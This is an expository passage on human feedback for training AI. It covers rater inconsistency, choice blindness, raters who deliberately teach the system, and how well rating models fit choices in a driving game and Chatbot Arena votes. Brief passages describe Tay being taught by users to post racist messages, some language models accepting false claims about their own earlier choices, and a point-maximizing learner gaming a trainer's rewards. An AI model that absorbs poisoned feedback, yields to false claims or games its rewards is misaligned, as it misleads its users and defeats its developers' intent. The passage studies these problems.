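Zhao and colleagues had the same experts judge the same paintings in both formats, which removes one weakness of the Bansal study. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they chose between two paintings, but on only 28.7% when the researchers worked out the winners from their scores. The experts always did the scoring first, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped them agree when choosing. The choices took about 108 hours of the experts' time, compared with 7 for the scores.

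Just as people use rating scales differently, they differ in how readily they call a tie when choosing between two outputs. One expert never called a tie, while another called one for about a quarter of pairs. Petrova and colleagues found a smaller difference by age. People aged 18 to 34 called a tie in 9.7% of overall verdicts, compared with 12.5% for those aged 55 and over.

Zhao and colleagues combined the two formats by using the choices to rank the paintings, then using a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to place that ranking on the 1-to-5 scale. Developers could do something similar with AI answers, using choices to separate close answers and a small set of agreed scores to establish whether any of them are good. The method needs items whose scores raters agree on, and these can be scarce. The experts agreed on fewer scores for the composition of figure paintings, which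 made it harder to place that ranking on the scale.

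## Whether the rater has a preference to report

One rater in the PRISM dataset scored the same exchange three times, giving the chatbot's reply a 10, a 50 and a 100 on a 100-point scale. The user had written "Hello", and the chatbot had answered, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The rating models described so far all assume that raters have some opinion of an output, even if errors, expectations or scale use affect how they report it. This rater may have had no opinion of the greeting.

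### Five things a response can be

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Kanye West is a good role model and the chatbot declines to take a side. A rater scores this reply 70 out of 100. There are at least five possible explanations:

| What the 70 is | Why the rater gives it | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A stable preference | The rater has long thought that chatbots should stay out of such debates | Ask again weeks later and in other words. The score should hardly change. |
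| A preference constructed on the spot | The reply strikes the rater as balanced today, but could have struck them as evasive | Remind some raters of balance and others of evasiveness. Their scores should differ. |
| An answer with no opinion behind it | The form requires a number | Ask again. The new score should be unrelated to the old one, and many raters should take a "no opinion" option. |
| A product of the question's wording | The form asks how "safe" the reply is, which makes caution look good | Give two random groups different wordings with the same meaning. Their averages should differ. |
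| A message to the system | The rater thinks the reply deserves a 50 but wants to encourage neutrality | Tell one random group that their scores will train a chatbot. Their average should differ from the other group's. |

The idea of answers without opinions comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 looked at surveys that asked the same people the same questions at different times. On several political issues, people's earlier and later answers were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people without an opinion may answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to seem ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

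A rater with a constructed preference, by contrast, does care about something. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about a political topic and answer based on whichever come to mind. Someone who values both balance and frankness may therefore score the reply about Kanye West differently on different days. If a rater chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on.

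The categories overlap. Wording can influence an answer by bringing some considerations to mind, so a score may be both constructed and a product of the wording.

### The argument that developers should check first

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have put great effort into combining raters' responses, but little into finding out whether the responses are preferences. Their argument has five steps:

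1. Training on human feedback assumes that raters have preferences about outputs and that the rating task captures them.
2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often assemble an opinion while answering.
3. They do so especially on abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden questions, which matter most for making AI systems behave well.
4. A real preference should lead to similar responses when people face equivalent questions, so inconsistency suggests a weak preference, no preference or a faulty question.
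5. Raters in existing datasets are often inconsistent, and their inconsistency leans in one direction, so it doesn't average out.

They conclude that developers should check whether responses are preferences before, or at least while, they improve methods for combining them.

The first step describes common practice, but training can work with less. The Boltzmann formula needs only stable probabilities of choosing each answer, whatever their source. Problems arise when those probabilities depend on something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question.

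Decades of research outside AI support the second step, but the third is more of an extrapolation. Converse's respondents answered questions about public policy, while a rater usually has two concrete texts to compare. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

The converse of the fourth step does not hold, because a consistent rater may still be reporting the wrong thing. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each rater could give an output the same score every time and still disagree with the other two. Collecting more ratings with the same form would not reveal the misunderstanding, but interviewing the raters might.

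The fifth step depends on the analyses of two datasets.

### Repeated exchanges in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same PRISM rater had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (about 20%) were inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 had both the same prompt and the same answer, and in 44 of those the answers also came from the same model.

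The researchers also report that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs with similar or, in most cases, identical prompts. Such a pool would include different answers to the same prompt, which a rater has good reason to score differently.

The 44 exact repeats are the best evidence. Their scores differed by 35 points on average, and by 90 at most. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by hand:

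| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A correct explanation of whether people can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The neutral reply about Kanye West | 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

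The categories depend largely on the content of the exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues coded a case as "no opinion" if they could not think of a plausible preference that would explain the scores. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were coded this way, which the rule almost guarantees. They acknowledge that other people might sort the cases differently, and that a missing opinion and a very unstable one can look the same to an observer.

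These cases don't show whether the problem is worse for questions about values. Only four of the 44 concerned such questions, but that may be because people repeat greetings more often than political questions.

Some of the differences could also come from contrast with the replies the rater had just seen, even if they have a consistent idea of what makes a good greeting.

Scores can affect training even when the rater has no opinion to report. The three scores for the greeting average 53, so a reward model trained on them by regression would learn to give a good greeting a mediocre score.

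### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning:

| Topic of the pair | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
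|---|---|---|---|
| Executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

People's ratings of the app moved in both directions, and the averages stayed almost the same. The average rating for the reactor fell by 15 points, so adding more raters would not remove the difference. One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

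The wordings may not be equivalent. Only one of the two app prompts specifies that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses. A single researcher decided which pairs should get equal ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the pairs. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. It is hard to see how the averages could differ so much if so few people changed their ratings substantially. The survey is too small to show how common such effects are.

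The claim that inconsistency leans in one direction comes from a different measure. The researchers used three language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. People with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). The half of raters with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half.

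This is a gap between two groups, though the paper's abstract describes it as a shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. If the groups are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

A more serious problem with the ratio is that careful raters can get a high one. Suppose every theme contains some mild requests and some severe ones. One rater gives 90 to every prompt about weapons and 20 to every prompt about privacy, and gets a ratio of 0. Another gives 10 to every mild request and 90 to every severe one, whatever the theme, and gets a ratio of about 1. The second rater is completely stable and arguably more careful. Raters who score whole themes as harmful will also tend to give higher harm ratings than those who score mild requests low, so the correlation could arise without any instability.

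The paper's best-known figure is that filtering reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To get it, the researchers simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and counting ratings above 50 as "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of low-ratio raters reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of high-ratio raters on 11. If the dataset has 150 prompts, these counts add up to 18.7%, so the published figure is probably their sum. Filtering out the high-ratio raters would then change only 17 verdicts, or about 11%. Removing half the raters at random would probably change some verdicts too, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

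Developers could not easily screen for high ratios in advance, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers tested explained almost none of the differences between raters.

### How inconsistent are people who do have an opinion?

People's repeated ratings also vary when a question has a right answer. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 photographs from 1 to 7 with a slider, then rate the same photographs again. The differences between a person's first and second ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91 points. In a second experiment, people rated how squashed ellipses were, which can be measured with a ruler, and the corresponding standard deviation was 0.97.

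On a 100-point scale, these would be about 15 and 16 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, roughly a third of repeated ratings would differ by 15 points or more. For the three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points. A 15-point difference is therefore poor evidence that someone has no opinion, since a person's repeated judgments of an ellipse differ by about as much.

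Larger differences are harder to explain this way. The same bell curves predict differences of more than 30 points in 5% or 6% of cases. The Goldman Sachs pair matches that rate, but the rates for the app and the reactor are about four times as high. Ordinary noise is also unlikely to explain a greeting that gets both a 10 and a 100.

The comparison is rough because Pombo and colleagues' participants rated everything twice in one session and might have remembered their earlier answers. To test this, the researchers paired each photograph with a person's name and later asked participants to rate it from the name alone. These ratings were so far from the originals that memory could have helped only a little. Allowing for memory raised the estimate for beauty from 0.91 to 1.00. But over weeks or months, people's tastes could change as well.

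A rater can have a stable preference and still give noisy ratings. In the beauty experiment, people's first ratings predicted 81% of the variance in their second ratings, even though individual ratings changed by almost a point.

Repeated pairwise choices are also hard to interpret. Under the Boltzmann formula, a rater who chooses A with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a gap of 1 and a β of 1, p is 0.73, so the two choices agree only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater with no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater. With 20 repeated pairs, the rater with a preference would be consistent on about 12 and the rater without one on about 10. That difference is too small to tell them apart, which would take more than a hundred repeats.

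Repeats are still useful for finding raters who are careless even on easy pairs, and they are cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 500 of 10,000 judgments adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also recommend letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty.

Another possible response is to use a more flexible rating model, with separate settings for each rater and item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this could describe many inconsistencies, but they object that different causes need different remedies. Developers can rewrite a confusing question, but they can't recover an opinion that a rater never had.

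### When the chosen answer changes

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly showed them the other face and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps as they happened. Many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset. After half of their choices, they saw one answer labeled as their choice and explained why it was better. Four of these times, it was the answer they had rejected.

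Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without comment. Wu used language models to sort the written explanations, then checked the results by hand:

| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details of the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the answer that replaced it | 42 | 21.0% |
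| Only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The replacement wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the sun and moon. The participant praised the replacement as specific and accurate.

The 91% is an upper limit on how often people failed to notice. Participants may have suspected a fault in the website and said nothing, or explained the choice they remembered making. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

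The experiment is stronger evidence about explanations. In 42 cases, people gave reasons that fitted an answer they had rejected moments earlier. Developers who ask raters to justify their choices should therefore not assume that the justifications describe how they chose.

Participants had already chosen when the swap took place, so an ordinary annotation system would have recorded their original choices correctly. Failing to notice a swap doesn't mean the choice was arbitrary. Somebody may have good reasons for preferring one of two unfamiliar texts and forget within seconds which was which. The 69 explanations that described the original answer, which was no longer on the screen, suggest that many participants remembered something they had liked about it.

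To learn whether the original choices were stable, researchers would have to show people the same pairs again days later, without swaps. Wu lists this as future work. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, not far above chance. This doesn't show that the choices were unstable, because people with firm but different tastes would also disagree.

Other experiments suggest that a false record of a choice can change later preferences. In studies Wu cites, people's choices of faces shifted towards the ones they had been told they chose, and secretly reversing people's answers about politics changed how they intended to vote. These results fit the view that people construct some of their preferences, partly from what they believe they chose before. Showing raters their earlier answers could therefore affect their later ones.

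Language models are not a dependable replacement for human raters here. Wu told 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When its earlier reasoning was missing from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models were more likely to accept the claim when their first preference was weak. A later section covers Wu's experiments on how swapped labels affect reward models.

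### Judgments meant to teach

A rater can also have a clear preference and deliberately report something else. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer, but many people reject very unequal ones.

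In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half supposedly from other people and half from an AI system. The researchers told about half the participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did. The two groups responded alike to offers of $4 or more.

Participants might have wanted better offers for themselves in the later session, so in a second experiment the researchers told some participants that only other people would face the AI. These participants also rejected unfair offers more often, which suggests that they wanted the AI to be fair.

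Participants gave up little by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents, and only if the computer chose that round. A webcam symbol also reminded the training group that an AI was learning from them, and some may have acted more fairly because they felt watched.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies showing that people change their behaviour to instil desired habits in an AI. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

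*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments in which the AI had a different role. Some participants trained an AI to respond to proposals they would make themselves in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and again later, by teaching the AI to accept their own low offers, but they still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as intuition overriding calculation, but someone could also decide after careful thought that an AI should not accept unfair treatment.

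A chatbot's score can therefore depend on what the rater thinks the developers will do with it. A user who finds chatbots too cautious may give a thumbs-down to a refusal they think is correct. Treiman and colleagues recall a more hostile case from 2016, when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages and the company shut it down within 16 hours.

The virtual dog experiment showed that people's feedback depends on how the learner usually behaves. Mark Ho, who worked on that experiment, and colleagues argued in 2019 that people use rewards and punishments mainly to communicate what they want, not as rewards for the learner to maximize. Suppose a trainer takes away 1 point when a dog leaves a path and gives it 2 points when it returns. The trainer means that the dog should stay on the path, but a learner that maximizes points will leave and return over and over, gaining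 1 point each time. The trainer never preferred this behaviour to walking straight ahead, and the mistake comes from adding up the trainer's messages as if they were rewards.

Teaching doesn't necessarily make the data worse. If the trainer and the developers both want the dog to stay on the path, a system that interprets the feedback as instruction can learn faster. But the developers need to know whether the trainer was teaching.

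### Tired and distressed raters

Raters may tire during a shift, which would probably make their choices less reliable. This amounts to a lower β. The extra errors could average out, unless tired raters take the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

Distress might instead push raters in a particular direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgments in this condition, and it raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points. If they would otherwise choose it half the time, the overall share rises to 53%:

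0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

Collecting more judgments under the same conditions only confirms the 53%. A reward model that fits this figure exactly will give the comforting reply 0.12 more reward than the other.

Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the responses within each group have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

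All these figures are illustrations, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, not measurements of raters. They cite evidence of psychological strain in related work, mainly among content moderators who see violent and abusive material, often for low pay and with little support. The same companies may employ both moderators and raters who compare chatbot answers, and some of the conversations raters compare are about abuse or suicide. There is little direct evidence of strain among these raters, and the paper gives no evidence that strain changes their choices.

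Their central prediction is that raters will increasingly favour validating replies as their exposure to distressing material grows. Only companies with records of individual raters can test this. A change over time would not be enough to confirm it, because the topics, instructions or models might also have changed. A cleaner test would randomly assign raters distressing or neutral material, then give them all the same pairs of replies at the beginning and end of their shifts. If strain has the predicted effect, raters who saw distressing material should choose more of the comforting replies at the end. If they are only tired, they should choose less consistently, without favouring comforting replies.

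## Which model best predicts people's judgments

A good rating model should predict judgments that researchers did not use to fit it. Most of the tests below use either choices between short stretches of a simple driving game or votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

### How researchers compare models

The usual measure is the average loss described earlier, also called cross-entropy, and lower numbers are better. A model that gives both options a 50% chance every time has a loss of 0.69. Confident errors are penalised heavily. If a model gives an option a 99% chance and the rater rejects it, the loss on that choice is 4.61. A simpler measure is accuracy, the share of choices in which the rater picked the option the model had given the higher chance.

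Models with more adjustable settings usually fit the data they were fitted to better, so researchers test them on judgments left out of the fitting. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, fit the model to nine and test it on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been the test.

Even a perfect model can't reach a loss of zero if people disagree:

| Share of choices that go to the more popular option | Best possible accuracy | Lowest possible loss |
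|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |

How accurately a model can predict judgments depends on why people disagree. Suppose half the raters always choose answer A and the other half always choose answer B. A model with one reward per answer can only guess, but a model with separate rewards for each rater could predict every choice. If each rater instead wavers between A and B, separate rewards won't help. To find out which is happening, researchers need several raters for each pair and some repeated judgments from the same rater.

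People can disagree a lot when answers are similar. In their study of AI judges, Feng and colleagues found that two people chose differently on 33.2% of close pairs. A model that names one winner per pair could then match a person's choice on such pairs at most 79% of the time.

A model can predict people's judgments well and still be wrong about how they make them. For example, a rater who compares two answers to the same prompt against a typical answer makes the same choices as one who compares them against the best possible answer. The Boltzmann formula also follows from several different assumptions. Yellott derived it from fluctuating impressions, Luce derived it from an axiom about odds, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a broader probabilistic model of reward.

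### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with a game in which a van moves around a grid of 100 squares. They described the rewards to participants as money:

| Event | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Moving on ordinary road | −$1 |
| Moving on brick | −$2 |
| Entering a square with a coin | An extra $1 |
| Entering a square with a roadblock | A further −$1 |
| Reaching the destination, which ends the game | $50 |
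| Hitting a sheep, which ends the game | −$50 |

Coins stay on the map after the van passes, but a coin at most offsets the penalty for a move, so driving back and forth over one yields no net gain.

Participants read the rules, practised on maps that each taught one or two rules, and played twice on the map used in the study. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. For each pair, they could choose the left or right segment, call the two the same, or answer "can't tell". The researchers left the "can't tell" answers out of the analysis.

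With chatbot answers, a surprising choice could mean that the rating model is wrong or that the rater values something unexpected. The researchers avoided this ambiguity by teaching people the payoffs in the game. Since the researchers knew what everything was worth, they could concentrate on how people turned those payoffs into choices.

Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on questions about the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 50 people and 1,812 choices, so the results describe attentive raters who understood the task, about a third of the original participants.

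| Model | Loss on unseen choices | Same loss as giving every actual choice a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Regret's three components, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model clearly predicted people's choices better than partial return, although both left a lot unexplained. We can't tell how much of the rest was predictable, because there were too few judgments per pair to measure how much people disagreed. The choices covered 1,245 different pairs, with an average of fewer than two judgments each. The researchers also counted "same" as half a choice for each segment, so even a perfect model has a loss of at least 0.69 on each "same" response.

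The gap between the models also depends on which pairs people saw. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret favour different segments. This makes it easier to tell the models apart, but probably exaggerates their difference on ordinary pairs.

### Where the van starts and ends

To check whether the values of a segment's first and last squares influenced people, Knox and colleagues grouped pairs of segments by their difference in partial return. Within these groups, people tended to prefer the segment that moved the van to a better position, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

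The researchers then let the data determine how much each component counts:

| | Value of the starting square | Rewards within the segment | Value of the final square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the final square almost as much weight as the rewards along the way. They gave the starting square about half the weight it has in the regret model, so their judgments fell midway between regret and bootstrapped return with correct beliefs.

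In the earlier example of two robots in the seven-square grid, one moves away from the goal next to it and the other moves towards the goal from the far end. The first is 3 points better on bootstrapped return, and the second is 2 points better on regret. With the fitted weights, they score −2.35 and −2.52, which is nearly a tie. The average participant would apparently give some credit for a good position and some for a good move.

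Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed probability that a rater clicks at random, which Christiano and colleagues had earlier assumed to be 10%. This did not improve any of the models' predictions, perhaps because Knox and colleagues had already excluded the careless participants.

Nothing in the delivery game depends on chance, so the data can't distinguish regret from change in expected return. Participants may also have used a rule of thumb that often gives the same answer as regret but doesn't require calculating values, such as preferring the van that heads for the destination.

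### What an agent learned from the choices

Knox and colleagues next used each rating model to estimate the payoffs from people's choices, as if the payoffs were unknown. They then worked out the best way to drive under each set of estimates and scored it by the true payoffs, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1.

With about 180 or more choices, both models always led to a score above 0.9, although the regret model's was usually a little higher. With between 18 and 91 choices, the regret model reached 0.9 more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant except with the smallest training sets. A model that used bootstrapped return with correct values never did better than the regret model.

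Partial return reached this level only after the researchers collected a second round of data to help it. Trained on the 1,437 choices from the first round, the partial return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999. The first round had no pairs in which one game ended a move or two before the other, so partial return couldn't determine whether an extra move costs money or earns it, the problem of the unknown constant described earlier. The second round included such pairs.

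The researchers also tested the recovered payoffs on 100 other maps with the same true payoffs and found no significant difference between the two models. Regret's better predictions therefore helped most when data was scarce or lacked the right kind of pair, and the benefit may not carry over to new maps.

### Changing what raters pay attention to

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used similar games to try three ways of making people's judgments fit a given model. The first showed participants each segment's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling them to use it. The second taught participants to calculate one of these quantities and had them practise choosing by it. The third changed only the question participants were asked.

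The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended model when that model makes no random errors. The comparison groups received no intervention.

| Intervention | Intended model | Comparison group | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing partial return | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing regret | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching partial return | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
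| Teaching regret | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching partial return, then testing on a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teaching regret, then testing on a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Asking which path has better immediate outcomes | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Asking which path reflects better decision-making | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the quantities worked well, but developers can do this only if they already know the rewards they are trying to learn. The groups in these two experiments had about 40 people each, and the other groups had nine or ten. The trained participants also answered a question that named the quantity they had learned, such as which path had the highest "score so far", so the effect did not come from training alone.

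Training in regret did not carry over to a new game with a spaceship and different payoffs. Participants trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, and were less confident that they could work out the quantity they had been taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning two games and a demanding calculation was too tiring. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained group's choices already matched regret 72.9% of the time.

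In all four pairs of experiments, the comparison groups' judgments matched regret more often than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports Knox and colleagues' result with new participants. People also seemed to find regret a more sensible standard. On a scale from 1 to 7, those trained in regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3, while those trained in partial return rated theirs at 4.2.

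A closer fit between a rating model and people's choices did not always make the payoffs easier to learn. Participants trained in partial return followed it much more closely than the untrained group, but their choices were less useful for recovering the payoffs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial return itself. If a rule hides some of the information developers need, raters who follow it more closely reveal less of that information.

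The version with random tunnels could separate regret from change in expected return, because a sensible move could turn out badly. When ten people answered the neutral question, their choices matched change in expected return 67.8% of the time and regret 65.9% of the time, too close to decide between them. The match with regret fell to 61.2% when people were asked which path reflected better decision-making, a question meant to favour regret. Asking which path they would prefer to start with, the question described earlier, raised the match with change in expected return only to 69.4%, but unexpectedly made the choices significantly more probable under the regret model.

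In most of the experiments, the choices that best fitted a model came from the group steered towards that model. This suggests that these interventions did more than help participants learn the payoffs, which should have made their choices fit every model better.

How well a rating model fits depends partly on what the raters were asked to do. Regret predicts better than partial return when people know the payoffs and answer a neutral question. When people have been trained or the question is worded differently, partial return can predict about as well. Developers who compare rating models should therefore use the instructions and screen their raters will see.

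### One score per chatbot

Choices between two answers to the same prompt can test the Boltzmann formula itself, but they can't repeat the test of regret, because the baselines cancel. One large source of such choices is Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed chatbots. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, report that the site collected more than two million votes in its first year.

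The site uses the formula, often called the Bradley–Terry model in this setting, to give each chatbot one score. That score averages over many prompts and voters, whereas a reward model scores each answer. If the formula fits the site's votes badly, the cause may be the averaging rather than how individuals choose.

The formula is especially inaccurate when options resemble each other. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented drinks market. Half of all customers want a cola and half want something else, so Pepsi and Coke each win 50% of the time against 7-Up. Nearly all customers prefer Pepsi to Coke, so Pepsi beats Coke 98% of the time, but the formula predicts 50% because the two do equally well against 7-Up.

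Chatbots show a much milder version of this problem. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and compared how decisive they were with what the formula predicts:

| Chatbots compared | How decisive the votes were, relative to the prediction |
|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 times |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 times |
| Models from one lab | 1.12 times |

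If these figures multiply the logarithm of the odds, a newer version expected to win 60% of votes against its predecessor would win about 64%. The proposed explanation is that two similar answers share most of their content, so voters can focus on the few details that differ. The effect did vary with how similar the answers were in wording and formatting, and it remained after checks for ties, prompts, topics and timing.

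Thurstone's full law can describe this effect. It uses the spread of the difference between two impressions:

variance of the difference = variance of first + variance of second − 2 × covariance

If two chatbots tend to impress people on the same prompts, their scores have a high covariance and the difference between them varies less. A chatbot with a small average advantage then wins more of the votes. If the two chatbots' scores have equal variances, a correlation of 0.47 would make that advantage 1.37 times as large, relative to the standard deviation of the difference, as it would be with no correlation.

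Ameli and colleagues fitted models of this kind to Arena votes, combining Thurstone's covariances with the Boltzmann curve. They note that researchers usually prefer this curve to Thurstone's bell curve because it is easier to compute and allows more upsets, which fits real data better. For chatbots, allowing some pairs to be more alike than others may matter more than the exact shape of the curve.

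The practical gains so far are modest. On held-out votes, ordinary scores put the odds between related chatbots about 9% too close to even. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* describes a correction with four to six extra settings that roughly halves this error but hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. For newly released chatbots, the improvement in head-to-head odds was too small to establish.

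### Ties and circles

The correction improved predictions mostly by handling ties better. The basic formula doesn't allow for ties, and a common workaround counts each one as half a win for both chatbots. Another method, published in 1967, assumes that people call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. If evenly matched chatbots tie a third of the time, this method predicts that chatbots whose worth differs by 2 will tie 15% of the time when β is 1.

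With one threshold for all pairs, the tie rate depends only on the gap. But two equally good chatbots may tie often if they write in the same style and rarely if they don't. Ameli and colleagues found that this method and a similar one from 1970 had errors of more than 10% on ties. Giving each chatbot its own tie settings reduced the errors about a hundredfold, though this measures how well the model fitted observed votes, which is easier than predicting new ones.

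One score per chatbot also rules out circles of preferences like those Tversky found. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives an example from early Arena data with three small chatbots: RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. GPT-4 still beat every other chatbot in the selection more than half the time. A circle like this can arise by chance if one of the pairs has few votes.

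A group's preferences can also be circular when no individual's are. Suppose a third of voters rank three chatbots X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. No single set of scores can reproduce all three results.

One remedy is to assume several rankings instead of one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for choices made by language models, and adds a chance that the model picks at random. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes another remedy, the General Preference Model. Its score for a pair of answers must change sign when the answers swap places, but it doesn't have to be a difference between two rewards, so the model can represent circular preferences. The first remedy suits voters with different tastes, and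 the second can also represent one person who chooses in circles. Votes pooled across people don't show which of these is happening.

### When the other options count

DeepHalo is a neural network that drops the assumption of fixed worth altogether. It starts with an option's own worth, then adds an adjustment for each other option on the list, for each pair of other options, and so on. In the decoy effect, for example, the poor third phone would add to the worth of the expensive one. Zhang and colleagues tested it on people's choices of hotels and transport. The losses below are for unseen choices:

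| Data | Luce's rule with fixed worths | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Trips to the shops in the San Francisco area | 1.726 | 1.526 |
| Trips to work in the San Francisco area | 0.948 | 0.807 |

For shopping trips, adjusting for single options and pairs of options was enough, because larger combinations hardly improved the fit. Some of the gain may come from differences between travellers who have different options, rather than from the influence of other options. Someone without a car, for instance, may have different tastes from someone who could drive.

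Another dataset, of 81,086 trips in London, included details such as cost, travel time and age. Luce's rule with a simple formula for worth had a loss of 0.864. A neural network that still scored each option independently of the others reduced this to 0.683, and DeepHalo reduced it to 0.643. About four-fifths of the total improvement therefore came from a better description of the options and the travellers. A team whose reward model predicts poorly may gain more from a better measure of each answer's worth than from a new theory of choice.

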